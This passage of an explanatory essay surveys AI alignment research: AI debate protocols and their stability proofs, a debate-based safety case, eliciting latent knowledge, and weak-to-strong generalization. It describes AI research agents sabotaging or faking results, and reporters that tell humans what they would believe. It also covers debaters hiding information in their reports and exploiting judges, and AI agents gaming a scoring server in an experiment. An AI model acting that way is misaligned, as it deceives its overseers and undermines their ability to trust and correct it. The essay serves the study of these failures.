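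The 2018 theorem is still correct because it concerns debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the flaw. But the central claim is false as a general rule about debaters with limited computing power. Irving and others had raised this possibility years earlier, and the physics debates added evidence that liars can create these situations deliberately and in ordinary language. Amplification has the same weakness, because a person can unknowingly split a question into parts that the model can't answer.

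Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if a random search would turn up a flaw when the argument is wrong, either because the argument is short or because only a large number of flaws could overturn it. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments like that.

### Making the liar find the error

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2023) removed the need for unlimited computing power, but their debaters had to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a repair that keeps debates short. The corrected proof is in Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The debaters now have different jobs:

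1. The prover answers the question and splits the argument for that answer into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and they continue until a person can judge what is left.

The prover earns points for correctly saying whether the estimator's probability for a subclaim is too high or too low, and the estimator loses the same number of points. Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can only guess, and will probably choose a true subclaim, for which the estimate was off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the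 error shrinks to about one percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing from a flaw that neither side can find.

But an estimator can use the same method against an honest prover, by casting a little doubt on every step of a long, correct argument. The protocol can't distinguish this case from the dishonest one, so it rejects both and accepts only arguments that survive a little doubt about each step.

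### A formal measure of fragility

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. Start with the true answers to the subclaims, and suppose that each one flips with a probability of at most ε, with any pattern of correlation between the flips. The argument is ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if, for every ε,

P(the conclusion flips) ≤ ρ × ε

The smallest ρ for which this is true measures how fragile the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. Suppose 40 of 60 studies are favourable, so at least ten of those 40 must be wrong before the majority disappears. In the worst case, errors always come in groups of ten, chosen at random from the 40. Each favourable study is then wrong with probability 1/4, but the conclusion flips every time, so ρ is 4. If each study instead has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion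 has at most a 4% chance of flipping.

The same calculation works for other kinds of argument:

| How the conclusion depends on its subclaims | ρ | Highest chance that it flips, if each subclaim has a 1% chance of flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 60 true subclaims is enough | 1 | 1% |
| More than half of 60 studies must be favourable, and 40 are | 4 | 4% |
| All 5 subclaims must be true | 5 | 5% |
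| More than half of 99 studies must be favourable, and 50 are | 50 | 50% |
| All 60 subclaims must be true | 60 | 60% |

For a fully conjunctive argument, ρ is the number of subclaims, and the inequality is the worst-case formula for necessary assumptions. In other arguments, the number of subclaims can be a very misleading measure of fragility. For example, the argument from 60 studies is slightly less fragile than a five-step proof.

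The safety argument doesn't need to assume stability, but the protocol is less useful without it. If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, the prover loses and the question goes unanswered. A dishonest prover still can't win on average.

The repair also requires an honest prover to know the correct answer to every subclaim that might come up. The estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover, and training has to find a good estimator. The proof shows only that one exists, and it constructs the estimator by a procedure that nobody can run, because each step requires the true answers. The size of this estimator also includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, about a billion for ten, so each split has to be small. An argument that cites 60 studies at once would have far too many subclaims.

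Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for splitting up questions. Someone replied by asking whether she was worried that a small estimator might exist but be useless in practice.

An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities of the subclaims. Three coauthors found the error and corrected the definition. An error like this is much harder to find in an assumption as loose as "lying is harder than refuting a lie".

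### What changed in October 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the estimator's probabilities with a simpler choice. After one debater splits a claim into subclaims, the opponent can either win the debate by showing that the split is too sensitive to small errors or pick a subclaim to examine further.

Suppose a conclusion needs the support of a majority of published papers, and a debater claims that two thirds support it. If there is actually no majority, at least a sixth of all the papers must be misdescribed. An opponent who picks at random from the supposedly favourable papers has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a misdescribed one. This lower bound is 1/ρ, and the same relationship holds for any rule for combining subclaims. If the debater instead claims that 50 papers out of 99 are favourable, the opponent can object that a single error would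 change the result.

With d levels of splitting, the chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, the minimum chance is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates give a 99% chance of catching the lie. With 60 subclaims at each split, checking everything would mean looking at 778 million items. But in the earlier logic trick, each split has two subclaims that must both be true, so ρ is 2. Ten levels then give a minimum chance of 1 in 1,024, which is no better than picking one of the 1,024 assertions at random.

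The new protocol covers the same class of stable arguments as prover-estimator debate but has stronger guarantees. Its guarantee applies to each question separately rather than on average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy against any opponent, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator's winning strategy could depend in complicated ways on what the prover was doing. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

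They also proved that no protocol can do much better for these arguments if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. This supports Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion that judges can trust arguments in which random checks would find a flaw if there were one. Further progress requires more knowledge about how people judge.

### The safety case built on debate

A debate protocol is only part of a safety argument. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tried to write out the rest. Their example is an AI agent that does AI research for the company that built it. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out something like a research paper, and is then reset. The main worry is that it might sabotage the research, for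 instance by faking results.

Their argument needs four claims, and the evidence for them differs greatly in quality:

| Claim | What would support it | Can anyone test it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible | A proof that such players exist, signs that training has levelled off, and exploration guarantees | Partly, but nobody knows how to get exploration guarantees |
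| A system that plays well gives wrong answers only rarely | A proof about the protocol, reliable human judgments, and stable arguments | Partly, since researchers can test judges on questions with known answers |
| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training on debates about the system's own work | Largely, by checking that this training is set up correctly and happens often enough |
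| Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm | Limits on what the agent can do, and estimates of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Partly, through expert attempts to plan an attack |

Exploration guarantees are evidence that a model isn't missing rewards by avoiding certain strategies. For example, a model might never try a strong counterargument, to keep training from reinforcing it. One proposed test is to freeze the prover and train the estimator further against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the estimator probably wasn't missing much reward. This result would be less convincing if the estimator was still avoiding some strategies during the further training.

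In the low-stakes setting, a few mistakes can't do much damage before the next round of training. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets and about ten of them (0.1%) are bad. The sketch treats every error as if a competent schemer had chosen it. Even so, if sabotage takes 100 bad actions, the agent is very unlikely to manage it, as long as it can't carry a plan from one run to the next. But if one bad action could be disastrous, the third and fourth claims fail.

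Human judgment may be the hardest part to test. Random mistakes should average out over training, but biases that people share won't. In a separate post, Irving noted that many organisations plan to use these methods for automated safety research, and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. Tests on mathematics might not reveal that optimism. Researchers also don't know how often real questions have stable arguments, and the sketch leaves that evidence blank.

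UK AISI didn't think that anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

### Is a longer list a weaker proposal?

| Version | Main assumptions | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate, 2018 | Lies are harder to defend than to refute; people judge well; training finds honest play and stays there | Honest answers to questions far beyond the judge's ability |
| After the physics debates, 2020 | As in 2018, but the argument is short, or only many flaws could overturn it | Honest answers only where random checks would find a flaw |
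| Prover-estimator debate, 2025 | An honest prover knows the subclaims and has a stable argument; the estimator has somewhat more computing power; training finds a good estimator; people judge the last step correctly | Correct answers on average, and no answer where arguments are unstable |
| Safety case sketch, 2025 | A protocol that resists obfuscated arguments; exploration guarantees; no serious shared bias among judges; training continues during use; low stakes | One research agent won't cause unacceptable harm in one restricted setting |
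| Instance-optimal protocol, 2026 | Stable arguments; people judge the last step correctly; debaters can follow the honest strategy | A lie is very likely to come to light on each question, after enough debates |

The original debate proposal already depended on most of the conditions added since 2018. It would have failed if a model avoided its best arguments, or if the judges all shared the same bias. Irving and colleagues discussed ten reasons to worry in their first paper, including that debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a liar. Writing such conditions down should make people less confident only if they had overlooked them.

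The stability condition is a new assumption, but it replaces a false one. An argument that needed the 2018 claim to be true of all realistic debaters could not succeed, so a longer list of assumptions that are uncertain but could be true is an improvement.

Debate is better understood now than it was in 2018, but the conclusions are narrower, which is the strongest objection to the newer versions. The original paper described debates about almost anything. The safety case excludes questions that involve value judgments and applies to one well-contained agent that is not extremely superhuman. If most important questions turn out to have only unstable arguments, debate could be perfectly safe but almost useless. The proof by Li and colleagues makes it hard to restore the original scope by inventing cleverer rules.

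### What experiments in 2026 found

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and incorrect beliefs about the general topic. A total of 507 people took part across five experiments.

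People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. When a single AI argued for one answer and took questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The groups started at different levels, so they ended about nine points apart, less than the 16-point gain from debate suggests. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. These improvements still leave accuracy far below what a safety case would need.

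The AI judges had mixed results. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could have been chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These results are relevant to the safety case because developers would have an AI judge most debates instead of people, to save human time. However, the safety case calls for a model trained to imitate human judgments, and Carro and colleagues used ordinary models.

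Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate produces better labels for training. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles with known answers, and scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

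Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points over hearing only from the proposer for three of the five pairs of models, although one of these gains was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no significant difference for the other two pairs. Debate helped mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the pairs where it helped, the critic was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

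Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single independent criticism provided nearly all the benefit. The experiment therefore supports using critics, but it hardly tests debate's central mechanism, in which the two sides keep narrowing their disagreement until a judge can settle it. The researchers also measured only label quality and did not train anything on the labels.

Carro and colleagues report that other researchers did train models through debate in 2026. In a study by Wells and others, accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and others found that debate led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) than ordinary AI feedback did.

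Honest answers may not be enough to make debate safe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines an earlier protocol in which a debater reports a series of probabilities and an opponent can challenge any of them. A challenged debater loses only if the judge measures a large enough error, which is at least 1/600 when the computation under debate has a sensitivity constant of 1. A debater can therefore shift many reports slightly to convey information about something the judge never asked about, and still win with the correct answer. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In a debate held in ordinary language, a debater could do something similar by choosing which true facts to mention.

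Holland and colleagues suggest checking for small errors that persist across several rounds. This gives the judge more work and limits only this one strategy. Their paper presents a mathematical model, so it shows that debaters have this freedom but not whether trained models would use it. The 2025 safety case defines honesty as giving correct answers. It may also need to claim that a debater can't do serious harm by choosing which true things to say.

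## Eliciting latent knowledge: rejecting a proposal on one failure story

Holland and colleagues described one way debate could go wrong without showing how likely it is. In 2021, Paul Christiano explained why such a story can be reason enough to drop a proposal. He wanted training methods that avoid what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. If he could tell one plausible story in which a method produced such an AI, or cost too much to compete with ordinary training, he rejected the method and looked for another.

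He could reject a proposal without knowing how probable its failure story was. For instance, he told a story against training on human feedback in which an AI quietly gathers resources and uses them to fake what the cameras show. He thought this was likely to happen eventually but far from certain, and that it might take a long time. The story still counted against the method because nothing he knew about the world ruled it out.

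This test can give a very different result from counting assumptions. A safety argument with five necessary assumptions, each 99% likely to be true, has at least a 95% chance of holding, while an argument with one assumption that is 50% likely has an even chance. Christiano would reject either one if he could describe a believable way for one of its assumptions to be false. Whether the assumptions tend to fail together wouldn't matter to him, because he isn't combining probabilities. An argument with fifty steps would pass if nobody could find a plausible way for any of them to fail.

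In their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues used such a severe test because they feared that a method that works for human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards as models are scaled up, with little warning and too little time to develop a replacement. They wanted methods that work however capable the models become and whatever they learn.

### The vault and its two reporters

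The report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's research organisation. The problem it poses grew out of his earlier story about knowledge that amplification can't reach. In its example, a vault holds a diamond. An AI model called the predictor receives camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search then picks the actions whose predicted video looks best to people.

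Some plans would produce a perfect video by tampering with the camera after the diamond is gone. To predict that video, the predictor must in some sense represent the fact that the tampering will happen. Developers want access to that information, so they add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

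Two different reporters would get all of those training questions right. The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people. Developers can't train on those cases because they don't know the right answers. If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it copies those mistakes.

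Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a case where it would produce a bad reporter. The builder must then either argue that the case is impossible or propose something new. To keep the cases simple, they assumed that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. They knew that a real model would be messier, but they required the method to work if a predictor happened to reason this way, "regardless of how likely that is".

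Borderline cases didn't count, so the breaker also had to show that the reporter gave a clearly wrong answer to a straightforward question about the physical world when the predictor clearly knew better.

### Three ideas and what broke them

One idea was to get better labels by having a person operate the vault by hand, try to fool observers, and then label the result truthfully. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer happens to check flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the question wrong, which gives the direct translator an advantage.

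The breaker responds by describing a reporter that imitates an ideal observer, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter scores perfectly in training. Later, the vault's AI corrupts the computer's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows, and the reporter reports that the diamond is safe. The proposal depended on people being able to understand every trick the AI might use.

The builder can reply that AI assistants, trained by amplification or debate, should teach people the missing science. Christiano and colleagues granted that these assistants might work perfectly but still found a counterexample. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors, might acquire knowledge with much less computation than any process that has to explain it. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold could take far less computation to train than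 one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The builder's reply therefore assumes that explaining takes about as much computation as predicting.

Another proposal was to penalize complicated reporters, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, whereas the direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. This assumes that translation stays simple as AI systems grow. But the dictionary may have to grow with the predictor, while the model of human thinking has a fixed size. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, atoms to molecules, and molecules to people before it can report how many people are in the room. For a large enough predictor, the human simulator could be the simpler of the two.

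The third idea relies on the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to compute whether a robber takes the diamond before it can compute what the final video looks like. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter that relies on late steps in the computation. An honest reporter can answer once the predictor has computed whether the theft happens, but a human simulator needs the video.

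A counterexample is a careful robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. The reporter that answers earliest is then the one that says "safe" as soon as it knows what people will believe. So the idea works only if the truth is always settled before people's beliefs about it are.

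In each of these rounds, the breaker found an assumption that the builder had not stated. Finding these assumptions is useful whether or not the proposals should have been rejected, because a developer could then test, for example, whether translation becomes more complicated as models grow.

### A failure story that fell apart

Christiano had proposed another way to deal with the great effort that explanation requires, which he called imitative generalization. Ordinary training picks whatever network predicts the video best, even if nobody can understand it. Imitative generalization would instead search for a change to people's picture of the world that they find plausible and that lets them predict the video with AI help. People who adopted the change would know what the predictor knows and could label the difficult cases.

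He told a failure story about this too. Suppose the best model of the world simulates individual atoms, and the video file is easy to read straight out of the simulated computer. The search favours models that are short and predict well. A statement about which atoms make up the diamond would lengthen the model without improving any prediction, so the search would leave it out. People would then have an accurate simulation but wouldn't know how to find the diamond in it.

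When Christiano examined this story more closely, he found it was impossible, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and can't simulate itself down to the last atom. So the story no longer counted against imitative generalization.

The relief was temporary. He reasoned that although an AI would have to treat some parts of the world approximately, it could still use concepts that are more fine-grained than ours, or just alien, and people would have the same trouble connecting them with diamonds. He thought this version of the failure story could probably happen. The report calls this problem ontology mismatch, and it was the main focus of ARC's research at the time.

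Requiring a story to be plausible does rule some out, since the atom story failed the test. But the repaired story may be harder to refute partly because it is vaguer. It describes a whole range of models, whereas the first version described a particular kind, which gave Christiano something to contradict.

A commenter on Christiano's account of his approach argued that developers can never consider every circumstance, so one can always say that the model learned a rule that works everywhere they looked and fails somewhere they didn't. To the commenter, that story seemed plausible for any method. Christiano answered that he starts from such stories but then has to specify the rule, the circumstance, and why the combination leads to disaster. He adds detail a limited number of times and accepts the story if it still holds together. He agreed that this takes discretion. The commenter did not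 object to the approach but doubted their own ability to apply it.

Others objected that real neural networks don't learn anything as tidy as a simulation of atoms. Christiano replied that he had never seen a safety proposal that works because a model's thinking is messy. He doubted that a method that fails on simple thinking would succeed on complicated thinking. His reply seems reasonable for the penalty on complicated reporters, since a messier predictor would probably be harder to translate. It gives less support to the claim that a model would use alien concepts at all.

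### Can any method pass?

Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible, because any method will go badly wrong under some conditions. If they are right, every proposal fails his standard, so the standard gives no reason to prefer one proposal to another.

Feasibility was one of his biggest concerns, but in 2021 he gave a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story. He based this estimate on "a soup of optimistic intuitions". He worked this way mainly because it was fast. Thinking of one way for a method to fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice, so a researcher can get through many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. He also expected to learn something even if he failed. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or find out why they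 can't, and a simple case in which every method fails would show what makes alignment hard.

Christiano also argued that modern machine learning relies largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at larger scales, so a simple algorithm for alignment might do the same. This is some reason to look for simple methods, but it doesn't show that one could meet his standard of never failing in one particular way. Machine learning algorithms became popular because they perform well on typical problems, and people use them even though they sometimes fail.

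Speed is a good reason to use failure stories when inventing methods, but the test doesn't help a company choose between several methods that have all failed it. Christiano used another kind of judgment there. He told a story that ruled out amplification as a complete solution, but still regarded it as the best strategy to start with. He also didn't want everyone to work as he did. He thought there was a good chance, perhaps 50%, that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter.

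The Alignment Research Center (ARC) soon had to rank proposals anyway, because it ran a contest. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a method could win without solving the problem if it survived every counterexample so far, so that the breaker would need a new one. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals in early 2022. It gave prizes to 32 and honourable mentions to another 24, for a total of $274,000.

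Several entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. In the simplest version, a dishonest reporter could encode information in its choice of words. ARC thought a reporter could nearly always do this, so it gave these entries only an honourable mention. Better versions stopped the reporter from choosing its words and checked that its answers were consistent with each other. The breaker then had to suppose that the reporter could hide its code in facts that nobody could check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption" and awarded these versions prizes.

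This again means counting assumptions, this time the breaker's. A failure story also requires everything in it to happen, so a method is in better shape if the story against it needs more unlikely things to be true. The ranking was rough, and the Alignment Research Center admitted to making many fuzzy judgment calls and using slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

Another group of entries resembled the optimistic view, common among machine learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest because each later change is small. The entrants proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that develops a second, completely different way of predicting, which at first has little influence on its output. To stay honest, the reporter would have to learn to translate all of this new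 way of predicting at once. Adding a human simulator for the new part could be easier, which would leave the reporter honest about only some of what the predictor knows.

### What became of the problem

At the end of 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. ARC expected to be much closer to a solution by the end of 2022, or at least to understand much better why the problem was difficult. Nobody has found a solution that meets the original standard.

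Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that one kind of solution can't exist. They considered training that rewards answers an evaluator believes to be true and has no preference between equally capable systems. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, the result may still be a system that predicts the evaluator's verdicts. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system will be dishonest.

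This result formalizes the human simulator problem with which the 2021 report began, and it proves that developers can't rule out a human simulator just by collecting more accurate labels. But the theorem doesn't establish how often training would produce the dishonest system, so someone content with a method that usually works could accept the theorem and continue with such a method. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model, like the penalties in the 2021 report. And Friedl and colleagues assumed that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside the ontology mismatch that had defeated imitative generalization.

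ARC moved on to a different question. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) recalls that the original problem made sense as philosophy but was hard to translate into experiments on existing models. In 2025, ARC set itself a goal that is easier to check, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding what a neural network will do. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. It is a poor way to find rare disasters, because a model that causes one in a billion cases will probably look fine in the first million.

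The alternative is to calculate the behaviour from the network's weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did this in 2026 for one simple type of network. For wide networks, ARC's estimates of the average output were more accurate than sampling, and it made them without running the network. However, these networks had random weights, and ARC is still working on trained ones.

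The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still uses failure stories to plan its research. During the contest, it rejected several proposals by imagining a human simulator so scrambled that nobody could recognize it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account from 2026, applies the same worry to ARC's own work, since analysing a finished network would be hopeless if its workings were scrambled in this way. ARC therefore plans to watch the network throughout training and record each new structure as it forms. The part of the agenda closest to the original problem, a tool for noticing when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold. The researcher could not say even roughly how it would work.

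Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026, after leaving to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Many of those methods depend on models generalizing well, so he expects them to fail together if they fail. He wants ARC's work to be a backup that would probably still succeed if training reliably produced models that seek reward. Patel (2026), summarizing an interview with him in *Paul Christiano*, reported that in November he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

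He now judges his own plan by listing its assumptions and giving odds. The plan depends on two main assumptions. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, which he gives less than an even chance. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. His 2021 estimate of 25–50% was for finding any method that survives all plausible failure stories, with no deadline, so the two estimates aren't comparable.

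The second bet closely resembles an assumption that the breaker attacked in 2021. Christiano and colleagues rejected the plan to teach people new science that year because explaining might take much more work than predicting. The new explanations have to meet a lower standard, since a computer has to use them but no person has to understand them. But ARC can't yet produce complete ones even for the simplest trained networks. Christiano thinks that if the bet is wrong, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

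## Weak-to-strong training: a short recipe that depends on generalization

Christiano and colleagues made a theoretical argument that a model might learn to repeat what people believe instead of reporting what it has worked out. Two years later, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to measure something similar. They wanted to know what happens when people supervise models far more capable than themselves. No such models existed, so they used a small language model in place of the people.

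The recipe is short:

1. Train a small model on a task, using correct answers. This is the weak supervisor, and it still makes many mistakes.
2. Use the supervisor to label new examples.
3. Train a much larger model, the student, on those labels.

The last step trains the student to match the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. Researchers hope it will learn the intended task instead, because a large model has already learned most of what it needs from its original training on text. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also represents whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only need to identify the task rather than teach it.

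To score the result, the researchers also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, and the measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%. A student that scores 75% has recovered 15 of the 30 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that copies the supervisor perfectly scores 60% and has a PGR of 0. At a PGR of 0.97, the student would be right 89.1% of the time. PGR is an average, so it doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes are harmless or include all the cases that matter most.

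### Good results on language, poor ones on preferences

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. They tried 22 language tasks, such as judging a text's sentiment, along with chess puzzles and predicting which ChatGPT reply people would prefer. The last task is the most like real alignment work, because developers use such predictions to train assistants.

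Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. The recipe worked worst on the preference task, which mattered most for alignment. Recovery there was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even for fairly small gaps.

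Two additions helped in some settings. One rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but with smaller students it did slightly worse than the plain recipe. The other was bootstrapping, in which the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which trains a larger one, and so on. With two intermediate models, this clearly helped in chess, but it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on preferences.

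The students also copied their supervisors to some extent, as Christiano had worried they would. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the data even once, because the student was learning the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 points on preferences and 15 on language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. With unlimited data, a student trained this way should become a perfect copy of its supervisor, with a PGR of zero. A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also warns against training for too long and finds that the main limits are the supervisor's quality and what the training rewards.

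More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. If that trend continued, human simulators would become less of a problem as models improved. But Burns and colleagues gave a good reason not to count on it. Imitating a human supervisor could be much easier for future models, because they will have learned a great deal about how people think and where they make mistakes, whereas the students in the experiment may have had no ready-made representation of how a small language model goes wrong. The students had also been trained on plenty of text by people who do these tasks well, and no such text will exist for tasks that only a superhuman model can do.

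### From 0.23 to 0.97

The best published result comes from a search by AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two people spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a chat-preference dataset, with small open models as supervisor and student. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

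Not all of the methods worked in new settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one reached 0.94 on checking mathematics but only 0.47 on code, though the code score was still twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, because it relied on the untrained student's guesses, which weren't good enough there. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they elicited the larger model's judgments poorly and that the method itself may be fine.

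These methods are more complicated than the three-step recipe. One that scored 0.93 looks for a "truth direction" in the student's internal activity, gives more weight to examples where this agrees with the supervisor, and adjusts the student by trying random changes and keeping those that make its answers consistent. It then combines 16 students trained this way. The methods became more complicated early on, but scores kept rising after complexity leveled off, so the extra parts don't explain all of the progress. The methods' weakness seems to be that they exploit quirks of the data and models the agents found them on, which a shorter method could also do.

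The agents also had help that the supervisors of a superhuman model would lack. They never saw the correct answers, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR calculated from those answers. Some agents gamed the task. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the supervisor. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. The PGR of 0.97 shows that a student can learn almost everything it needs from weak labels and its own knowledge, but not that anyone could find the right method for a task on which nobody knows the answers.

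### One assumption or several?

People disagree about weak-to-strong training partly because some count its parts and others count the assumptions behind its safety argument. It has few parts. Its safety argument can seem to need only one assumption, that good behaviour generalizes from cases people can judge to cases they can't, but that assumption may include several others.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, proposed a way to analyze such sentences in *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* (2021). He asked developers to write a "training story" with two halves. The training goal describes how the model they want should work internally and why such a model would be good. The training rationale explains why their training would produce that model rather than another that behaves the same way in training. He divided each half further,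 and the table applies these divisions to a student that checks whether code is safe to run.

| Part of the story | What it has to explain | For the code checker |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What sort of model the developers want | One that reports its own best judgment of whether the code is safe |
| Desirability | Why any model like that would be good | What the model counts as "safe" covers what people care about |
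| Constraints | What must be true of any model that this training produces | It agrees with most of the supervisor's labels |
| Nudges | Why training picks the wanted model from all those that meet the constraints | It already represents safety clearly, the supervisor's mistakes are hard to learn, and training stops early enough |

The constraints give no reason to expect the desired model, since a copy of the supervisor would satisfy them even better. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the nudges. In 2023, the nudges were strong on many language tasks but weak on preferences, and nobody could have predicted that difference from the recipe.

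"Good behaviour generalizes" therefore requires at least that the student has the right concept, that training finds this concept before the student learns to copy the supervisor's mistakes, that the student keeps using it where no supervisor can check, and that all this holds for larger models. If each condition has a 0.9 chance of being true, the chance that all four are true could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9.

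An advocate can reasonably argue for the top of that range. If all four claims are true because large models learn human concepts well, it is fair to treat them as one assumption. The results so far don't settle whether the claims share that cause. If they did, we would expect similar recovery on different tasks, and recovery varied a great deal. But the variation may have come from unusually noisy preference labels or poor methods, and the jump from 0.23 to 0.97 on a similar task suggests that the early methods drew out only part of what the student had learned.

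Researchers can't yet predict the outcome from the training. Brown and Young (2026) write in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that the field lacks "a principled understanding" of how an agent's training history determines what it will pursue somewhere new. They studied this in simpler agents that learned one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 training sequences and over 250 unfamiliar environments.

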